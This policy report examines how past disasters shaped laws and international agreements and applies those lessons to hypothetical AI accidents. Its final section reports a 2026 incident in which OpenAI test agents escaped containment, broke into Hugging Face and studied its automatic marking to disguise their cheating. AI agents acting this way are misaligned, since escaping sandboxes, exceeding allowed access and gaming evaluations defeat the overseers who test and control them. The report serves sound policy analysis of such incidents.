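About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. Countries that had suffered more than usual reported no more progress than the rest and, if anything, slightly less. This result held for each measure of severity and for baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. Japan and Chile both suffered economic losses far above their averages. Chile's rating rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 tsunami.

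This is good evidence that disasters do not automatically produce reform, but weaker evidence that they make no difference. Officials rated their own governments, and the international checklist they used can miss important laws. Japan's rating, for example, stayed the same even though the country created a new nuclear regulator in September 2012. An average over many floods and storms could also hide the effect of a few extraordinary disasters, the kind that a serious AI accident would most resemble.

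In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from the 50 American states, dating from 1990 to 2014. They compared changes in gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in states that had not. They included only shootings in which at least four people died, and left out gang crime and most family killings. These shootings caused about one in every 800 gun deaths.

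A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state by about 15 per cent over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. By a rough estimate, 125 people would have to die in separate gun murders to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. Shootings that got more television coverage were followed by more bills, but they also tended to kill more people, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage or the deaths prompted the bills.

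The effect on laws was very different. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures or, across all legislatures, on laws that tightened restrictions. The Republican response may be sincere, since many Republicans believe that armed teachers would stop a gunman and so see a school shooting as strengthening their case. After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, legislatures controlled by either party passed more restrictions. That finding rests on only 11 cases in which a state had suffered such a shooting the year before, but it suggests that a very large disaster may sometimes lead a party to act differently than it normally would.

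The people who classified the laws for the study often disagreed, so the results on tightening and loosening use only 37 per cent of the laws. The study also compares states with one another, so it cannot detect a shooting's effect on the whole country. Despite these limits, its main finding seems sound, and it matters for AI. After a shocking event, legislators propose more bills of every kind, and the majority passes those it already supported.

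### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Every country with nuclear plants got the same information at the same time from the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident she ordered the seven oldest to shut for three months. At the end of June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all its reactors by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

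France and Britain ordered safety reviews but kept their nuclear plants, and Britain approved a new one in 2016. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. It ran two of them from July 2012 to September 2013, and in August 2015 it began restarting reactors under stricter safety rules.

German politics can help explain these differences, but physical danger can't, since Germany is no more exposed to tsunamis than France. Germany had a strong Green party and a large anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so Merkel could return to a plan that officials and electricity companies knew well. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a Green-led coalition. Giving up nuclear power would also cost Germany less than France, because nuclear plants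 supplied less than a quarter of Germany's electricity and about three-quarters of France's.

Merkel said that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could lose control of a reactor, the remaining risk was greater than she had thought. That is a reasonable inference, but French ministers could have drawn it too. Her critics regard the nuclear exit as an overreaction, because Germany kept burning coal that the reactors could have replaced, and coal smoke kills people every year.

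### Two oil spills

American law on oil spills shows how little the size of a disaster can matter. Congress had been debating spill bills since the mid-1970s when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. One of the main obstacles was disagreement over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. After the spill, supporters of overriding state law gave way, and both chambers passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990. The law required new tankers to have double hulls, raised the limits on ship owners' liability, and provided a fund that could pay up to $1 billion per spill.

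Two more tanker accidents in 1990 helped the law pass. One ship spilled oil off southern California in February, and another caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico in June. Kingdon had noticed that a second disaster soon after the first can make people see a trend in what might otherwise have looked like a fluke.

The Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. The House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling that July by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans, most of whom opposed the bill, won the House in November. Congress's main response, two years after the spill, was a law that directed most of the water-pollution fines to the Gulf Coast states. The law kept the $75 million limit, set in 1990, on an offshore operator's liability for economic damage. BP had voluntarily waived that limit.

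In the twenty years between the spills, offshore drilling had become a partisan issue. Many politicians from the Gulf states wanted drilling to resume quickly, and no widely supported bill was ready. BP's promise of a $20 billion compensation fund also made a law seem less urgent. The Obama administration made most of the reforms instead. It broke up the agency that regulated drilling and issued new safety rules under its existing powers.

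### After 11 September

A new law after a disaster may correct a real fault, serve only as a gesture, or do more harm than the danger it addresses. The best way to tell is to ask whether the law would have made the disaster less likely or less harmful, whether anybody has the money and authority to carry it out, and whether its cost is reasonable. The 1938 clause on new drugs passes all three tests. American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is harder to judge.

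The September 11 hijackers carried small blades on board and got into cockpits through weak doors. Congress addressed both problems in its aviation security law of November 2001. Birkland points out that the debate also covered bomb detectors, checks on airport workers and many other ideas that specialists had discussed for years. He doubts that the attacks focused attention on what mattered most, though he thinks many of the changes were probably improvements.

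The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance and prosecution, became law six weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to Birkland, conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The national commission on the attacks did not report until 2004, so Congress chose many of its remedies long before the commission finished its investigation.

Some of those remedies were still good. The Act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and the commission later found that poor sharing had been a serious weakness before the attacks. Other parts are much harder to defend. The government used one section to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, and in 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it could not find a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.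 Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Defenders of the broader response note that no attack on the same scale has followed, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the new laws.

### AI law in a divided legislature

What follows is inference from these cases to the example accidents, in a legislature where each party can block the other.

After the agent escape, Congress would probably pass a law within two years. The bill with the best chance would be narrow, closely tied to the accident and already written. The AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors from both parties, fits that description. But as Cavers's remark about the earlier drug bills suggests, a ready bill may not address the accident that happens. For example, a power to order shutdowns would not help after the open-weight attack. In 1938 Congress noticed such a gap and filled it, but this took eight months.

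Broader measures, such as licences for frontier models, would face the same opponents after the accident as before. Some of them would have reasonable objections, as the growers did in 1938. The dispute that delayed the oil-spill law, over whether federal law should override state laws, has also arisen with AI. Wilkinson and colleagues note that President Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating it. A large accident might make overriding the states' laws hard to defend, as the Exxon Valdez spill did. It could also strengthen the case for overriding them, if companies persuaded Congress that fifty different sets of rules had made the emergency worse.

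If Congress did nothing, the states might move in opposite directions, as they did on guns. One might ban AI agents from power stations, while another paid for defensive agents to protect them. However, the parties had fixed positions on guns long before any of the shootings that Luca and colleagues studied, and their positions on AI are less settled. In that respect AI is more like the drug bill, since party membership made little difference when the Senate voted in 1935 to limit the FDA's power to seize products. The parties could still divide over AI in the first weeks after an accident, as they did over COVID-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic. Compromise would be much harder once each party had its own account of what went wrong.

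The type of accident would also matter. After the market cascade, financial regulators could do much under existing law, as the Obama administration did after Deepwater Horizon. After the open-weight attack, legislators would have to choose between protecting hospitals and restricting models that many businesses use for harmless purposes. The two parties would probably agree more easily on money for hospital computer security and longer prison sentences for hackers, much as Congress settled on school security and harsher penalties after Columbine.

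## Would governments cooperate across borders?

After a serious AI accident, governments would probably agree fairly quickly to warn one another about future accidents and to help in emergencies. They would be much slower to agree on limits on AI itself, if they agreed at all. In the past, governments have acted fastest when the harm crossed borders, nobody seriously disputed the cause, and an international body already had something to propose. AI has no such body, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, are rivals, though they have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

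### Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities did not evacuate Pripyat, the neighbouring town of nearly 50,000 people, until the afternoon of 27 April, and they told foreign governments nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak at Forsmark and sent hundreds of staff home. Then other parts of Scandinavia reported high readings, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, Soviet television acknowledged the accident in a few sentences.

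The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, recounts that the Soviet Union kept playing down the Chernobyl accident and gave a full account only on 25 August 1986, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By then, experts from about sixty countries had spent four weeks in Vienna drafting two treaties. An IAEA conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to warn others at once if an accident may send dangerous radiation across its borders, and to tell them when and where it happened and what they need to know to protect themselves. The other sets out how a country can ask for help and who directs and pays for the foreign teams.

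The treaty drafters could work so fast because they could turn existing guidelines into treaty language. The IAEA had existed since 1957, and both the Soviet Union and the United States were members. In 1984 it had published guidelines on emergency assistance between countries, and in 1985 it added guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. These were voluntary, and before Chernobyl governments had shown little interest in making them binding.

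The politics were favourable too, because within three weeks of the explosion both sides in the Cold War had publicly asked for roughly the same thing. Early in May, the leaders of the largest Western economies called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised his people more openness, and the accident had made that promise look hollow. On 14 May, he proposed an international warning system.

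The two treaties were also easy for governments to accept, because neither required anyone to build a safer reactor or close a dangerous one. Chernobyl's last reactor ran until December 2000. Governments adopted a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Even a duty to give warning can fail. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless amounts of radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals. No country reported an accident, and Russia denied being the source.

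### Other shocks and what followed

Chernobyl is the fastest case of its kind. The table sets it beside six other shocks.

| Event | Main help or obstacle | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hardly any harm abroad | No treaty; voluntary inspections from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Harm abroad, guidelines ready | Two treaties in five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision of the rules already under way | New binding health regulations in 2005 |
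| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Every large economy at risk, regulators already meeting | Financial Stability Board in 2009, Basel III from 2010 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Most of the harm inside Japan | A non-binding plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No international body in charge | No new agreement |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Disputed origin, hostile politics | A treaty adopted in 2025, without the United States |

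After Three Mile Island, foreign governments asked for American reports and reviewed their own plants. The accident had exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself, so there was little need for a treaty. It also led to the creation of INPO, an American body whose inspectors graded one another's plants. The Option Space notes that after Chernobyl, nuclear operators formed a worldwide association modelled on INPO. An accident that produces no treaty can still produce an institution that other countries copy after a later accident.

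SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries, killed nearly 800 people. The Chinese authorities concealed the first outbreak for months. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted revised International Health Regulations, which oblige a country to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of identifying it. The Option Space counts the regulations as less than a new treaty, but they are legally binding. The WHO's members had asked for the revision in 1995, eight years before SARS, and the outbreak made them finish it.

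After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments changed more than the rules on warnings. Wilkinson and colleagues think they cooperated because all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once and understood how the trouble was spreading. They also had places to meet. The G20, a group of large economies, had brought finance ministers together since 1999, and its leaders first met in November 2008. The following April, they turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. Bank supervisors then agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to fund at least 4.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money, up from 2 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent.

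Basel III limited what a powerful industry could do, so it is the most encouraging precedent for rules on AI. But it is not a treaty, and each country has to put the rules into its own law. The countries that negotiated it also wrote the rules for those that did not take part. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer economies suffered from the financial crisis but had little influence over the remedies.

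The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but no international body had the authority to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals and other vital services are off limits. That seems to give the attack too much credit, because government experts at the United Nations had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. Six weeks after WannaCry, another attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and did even more damage to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

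### COVID-19

Scientists cooperated on COVID-19 much better than governments did. Researchers in China and Australia published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies elsewhere used it to design vaccines that regulators began to approve before the end of the year. Governments then competed for the doses. An international scheme called COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021, mostly to poorer countries, and delivered about half of that. Rich countries had signed their own contracts first, because their governments would have struggled to justify sending vaccines abroad while their own citizens were dying.

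WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics and adopted one in May 2025. The United States had left the talks that January. It also rejected separate amendments to the health regulations, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that the treaty lacks binding commitments on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation. WHO members also postponed the hardest question, which is what countries should get in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. The treaty cannot open for signature until they adopt an annex on this question, and it comes into force only after 60 of them ratify it.

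The treaties that followed Chernobyl took five months to negotiate, while the pandemic treaty talks took more than three years, although COVID-19 killed vastly more people. One reason is that the pandemic treaty covers money, medicines and patents as well as warnings. Another is that the American and Chinese governments spent the pandemic blaming each other. This was easier because the virus's origin was disputed, whereas scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor.

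### Sputnik

A shock can also speed up a race between countries. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody and did little except send out radio beeps, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and a military research agency, ARPA, and passed a law to fund the training of more scientists and engineers.

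American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was well ahead. The two governments agreed on rules for outer space in 1967, ten years after Sputnik, but by then they had built thousands of warheads.

Sputnik was an achievement rather than an accident, so it is only a partial guide. An AI accident would resemble it closely if the accident revealed how capable a rival's systems were. Suppose the agents in the agent escape came from a Chinese developer and broke into power companies that American agents could not. Some officials in Washington would conclude that nobody should build such agents, and others would conclude that the United States urgently needed its own.

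### Conditions for an agreement

The Option Space proposes that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

- An established international body has the expertise and the diplomatic standing to bring governments together.
- There is clear evidence of what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders and directly affects several countries.
- Governments' interests are close enough to overcome their rivalries.
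- Somebody has a technical or legal solution ready.

Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise four factors. People have to see the event as a shared crisis rather than one company's or country's failure. Someone whose authority others accept must be able to make decisions quickly. Governments need existing ways to carry out those decisions, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures. Finally, the important parties must have enough reason to keep the reforms once the alarm has passed. Both lists include institutions and incentives, but The Option Space gives more weight to facts about the event, such as its cause and reach, while Wilkinson and colleagues give more weight to how people interpret it and who takes charge.

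Most of the cases fit. Chernobyl met all five of The Option Space's conditions. Fukushima is a useful comparison because it received the same top severity rating, its cause was clear and the IAEA was ready. The main condition it lacked was harm in other countries, and governments agreed only on a voluntary plan. WannaCry caused plenty of cross-border harm and had an easy technical fix, but there was no body to organise a response.

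COVID-19 fits less well. Its origin was in dispute and relations between the great powers were bad, yet it still led to a treaty, though a late and incomplete one. This suggests that the conditions affect the speed and strength of an agreement more than whether countries reach one. Chernobyl fits poorly with another claim by Wilkinson and colleagues, that lasting solutions are most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally. The fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and Europe. The United States suffered almost no harm but signed both treaties anyway, which was easy because they required so little of it.

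Having a solution ready can also matter less than it seems. The Option Space cites the example of the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. The Option Space says the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes by then. But DuPont did not promise to stop making the old chemicals until March 1988, six months after governments agreed to the treaty. The treaty seems to have created much of the market for the substitutes.

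The bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. The Option Space chose cases that people often mention in debates about AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different kinds of response. Both include failures but still rely mostly on famous events, with the usual bias towards shocks that changed something. Each list also comes from the same cases that support it, so those cases cannot test it independently. The Option Space acknowledges this limit and calls its conditions "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

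A fairer test would include accidents that few people remember. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A treaty banning biological weapons had been in force for four years, but it had no inspectors, and the two superpowers argued about the deaths for more than a decade. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. Sverdlovsk supports the condition about clear evidence. It may also be a better guide than Chernobyl to an accident in a secret military AI programme, which would not set off alarms abroad as Chernobyl's radiation did in Sweden.

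### Disaster diplomacy

The researcher Ilan Kelman has studied whether disasters bring hostile governments together. In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) he concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy that has already begun but seldom lead to new diplomacy, and that their influence usually fades within months.

Greece and Turkey were old rivals, but their foreign ministers had been holding friendly talks since the spring of 1999. That August, an earthquake killed about 17,000 people in north-western Turkey, and Greece sent rescuers. When a smaller earthquake struck Athens three weeks later, Turkish rescuers went there. The public sympathy made it easier for the ministers to continue their talks. That December, Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union.

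The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck two regions with civil wars. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and the rebels had already been moving towards talks, and they signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarrelled over how to share the foreign aid, and by 2006 they were back at war. The tsunami killed tens of thousands of people in both places, so the size of the disaster cannot explain the difference.

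Kelman's conclusion fits the wider list of cases surprisingly well. The health regulations were already under revision before SARS, the nuclear guidelines existed before Chernobyl, and bank supervisors had been meeting since the 1970s. But most of his cases are natural disasters, which give neither side an obvious reason to feel guilty or threatened. An AI accident that began in one country's laboratory and caused damage in a rival's cities would be a harder test.

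### Not knowing where the danger begins

Countries may fail to cooperate even if they all fear the same catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) shows why, using an experiment with students in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip anyone gave to a common pool. But if the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

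When players knew that the target was 150, most groups reached it. An equal share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 in total. If the others contributed their full share, a player who kept back one expensive chip would save €1 and lose €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, as groups also did well when it could be anything from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the players knew only that the target was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the group had given 100, each further chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Each chip also earned every player the usual €0.05, so a player who gave an expensive chip paid €1 and got back €0.20. That chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone was better off if everyone gave, but each player did best by leaving the others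 to give.

By the same arithmetic, giving becomes worthwhile once the target is known precisely enough. If the target lies within a range of 20 chips, an expensive chip returns €0.80 to the giver, which is still too little. If the range is 10 chips, it returns €1.55, which is enough. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply between wide and narrow ranges, as this arithmetic predicts.

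Governments negotiating over AI would be like the players with the unknown target, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it. A serious accident would show that the danger is real, but the experiments suggest that knowing this matters less for cooperation than knowing where the danger begins. After the agent escape, one government might think that the next generation of models was too dangerous to build, and another that three more generations could be built safely. Students playing for a few euros are a very simple model of states, and unlike these players, states can punish one another for cheating. Still, the result helps explain why governments so often agree that a danger is grave and then do little about it.

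### The United States and China

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses another game to examine when two rival states would stop racing towards superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both. Whether the states race depends on how bad they think this catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely.

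If two rival states are equally capable and the winner gains everything, then in one version of the model, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas then imply that both states race if they think the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it does not.

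An accident could therefore help by making both governments more afraid of losing control. In the middle range, it would also make trust valuable, because a hotline or an inspection could determine whether they cooperated. The two figures also depend on the winner's advantage. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. But if the accident convinced a government that the winner would dominate the world, the figures would rise again, as they presumably would have after Sputnik.

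The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 15 per cent is an assumption loosely based on surveys of researchers, the game has only one round, and some of the model's builders belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also makes the doubtful assumption that both states judge the catastrophe alike. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping says that AI must develop under human control.

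The two governments have nevertheless acknowledged some common interests. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

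The White House said that the U.S. and Chinese leaders had both adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". This difference matters much less than the fact that neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl at least names the kinds of facilities it covers and the kind of release that countries must report.

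The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that he hoped to work on the channel and exchange standards for testing models at a summit in Shenzhen, China (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

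A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. If the two governments were already accusing each other of causing a blackout, one of them might again refuse to talk.

There is at least as much evidence of rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI companies through a treaty, and that China cannot accept outside inspectors examining its confidential models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the September talks but said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump was against working with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*,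 2026).

In November, the United States and a group of partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. It covers AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, counts nine partners and condemns the pact in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had already described the United States and China as moving apart.

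The two kinds of evidence are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. Both kept building more nuclear weapons throughout. If Kelman is right that disasters only speed up diplomacy already under way, an accident in 2027 would most likely strengthen the incident channel that the two governments have begun, and would be much less likely to produce a joint pause, which they have not started negotiating.

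### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to broker one, presenting Britain as an impartial mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

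Burnham proposed this without waiting for a disaster, but he used a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry to make his case, saying AI tools had probably assisted it. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards will be hard to write. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

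Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2 December 2026) reports that the British government has since said it will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. This order is risky because Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law if the talks stall. It could also be sensible, since Britain's rules would not apply in America and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

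Alex Krasodomski, who worked on the Chatham House paper with Wilkinson, welcomes the plan but writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan. The second aim, on reporting incidents, probably has the best chance because Washington and Beijing have already accepted a version of it between themselves. Letting independent experts check developers would be much harder, since it would require China to give the kind of access that Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept.

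Even a vague compact could be useful later. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 had little effect until Chernobyl, when governments suddenly needed a text to work from. If the G20 ignored a British draft in 2027, governments might still use it after an accident in 2029.

### Which accidents would bring governments together?

Applying these cases to the four example accidents is inference, and it ranks the accidents differently from the way they ranked for public solidarity. The market cascade would probably divide the public most, but governments would be most likely to cooperate on it. Every large economy would lose money, and officials at the Financial Stability Board, the central banks and the bank supervisors already know one another. They could agree on limits for AI systems that trade and lend without settling anything about AI in general.

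The effects of the agent escape would cross borders, as Chernobyl's did, and a duty to warn other countries would be an obvious response. But there would be no equivalent of the IAEA to draft it. If the agents came from an American developer, the United States would be in the Soviet Union's position in 1986, and foreign engineers might notice the trouble before Washington admitted it. Much would then depend on whether Washington cooperated with other countries, as Gorbachev offered to do in May, or withheld information, as his officials had in April.

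After the open-weight attack, governments would probably help one another repair hospital networks and hunt for the criminals, as they do after other cyberattacks. They would disagree about restricting open-weight models, because countries without leading developers depend on them. Cooperation would be least likely after the targeting error, because one government would have killed another's citizens and neither would want to show its military systems to the other.

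## What happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026?

OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding out, and investigations, lawsuits and voluntary promises followed over the next four months. By early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed a law in response. The breach is the closest real event to the agent escape, so it allows a first check on the predictions of disaster research. Those predictions were fairly accurate about how the company and its critics would argue, but less accurate about disclosure. The breach could hardly test the predictions about panic, solidarity or revenge, because nobody died and most people noticed nothing.

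### Missed signs and a late discovery

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

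The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). The agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own network and a few accounts on other services.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided that the test could continue.

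The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July. It had lost control of them in the plain sense that it did not know there was anything to stop.

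### July and August

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a first account of the breach, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Two days later, the White House was monitoring the matter, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026).

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Work on the letter probably began before the disclosure, given how many people signed it.

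State officials were the first to make formal demands. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and asked for internal messages, model logs and protection for employees who reported wrongdoing. They also wanted OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show it could contain its models. On 24 August, Alabama opened its own investigation into OpenAI and Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

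On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It delayed the release of its next model, Astra, as well.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, but it gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent.

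The reviewers corrected part of OpenAI's first account. In July the company had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report still left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

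Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the breach prompted these admissions, while Axios reports only that they came in the weeks afterwards. If ITPro is right, OpenAI's admission made it easier, or more necessary, for its rivals to make their own.

### September

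Congress became more active in September, after a researcher's resignation had drawn attention to AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying the companies were developing AI irresponsibly. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made public an investigation of OpenAI. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little of what happened before and after the attack. He also cited the new warnings that AI might kill everyone.

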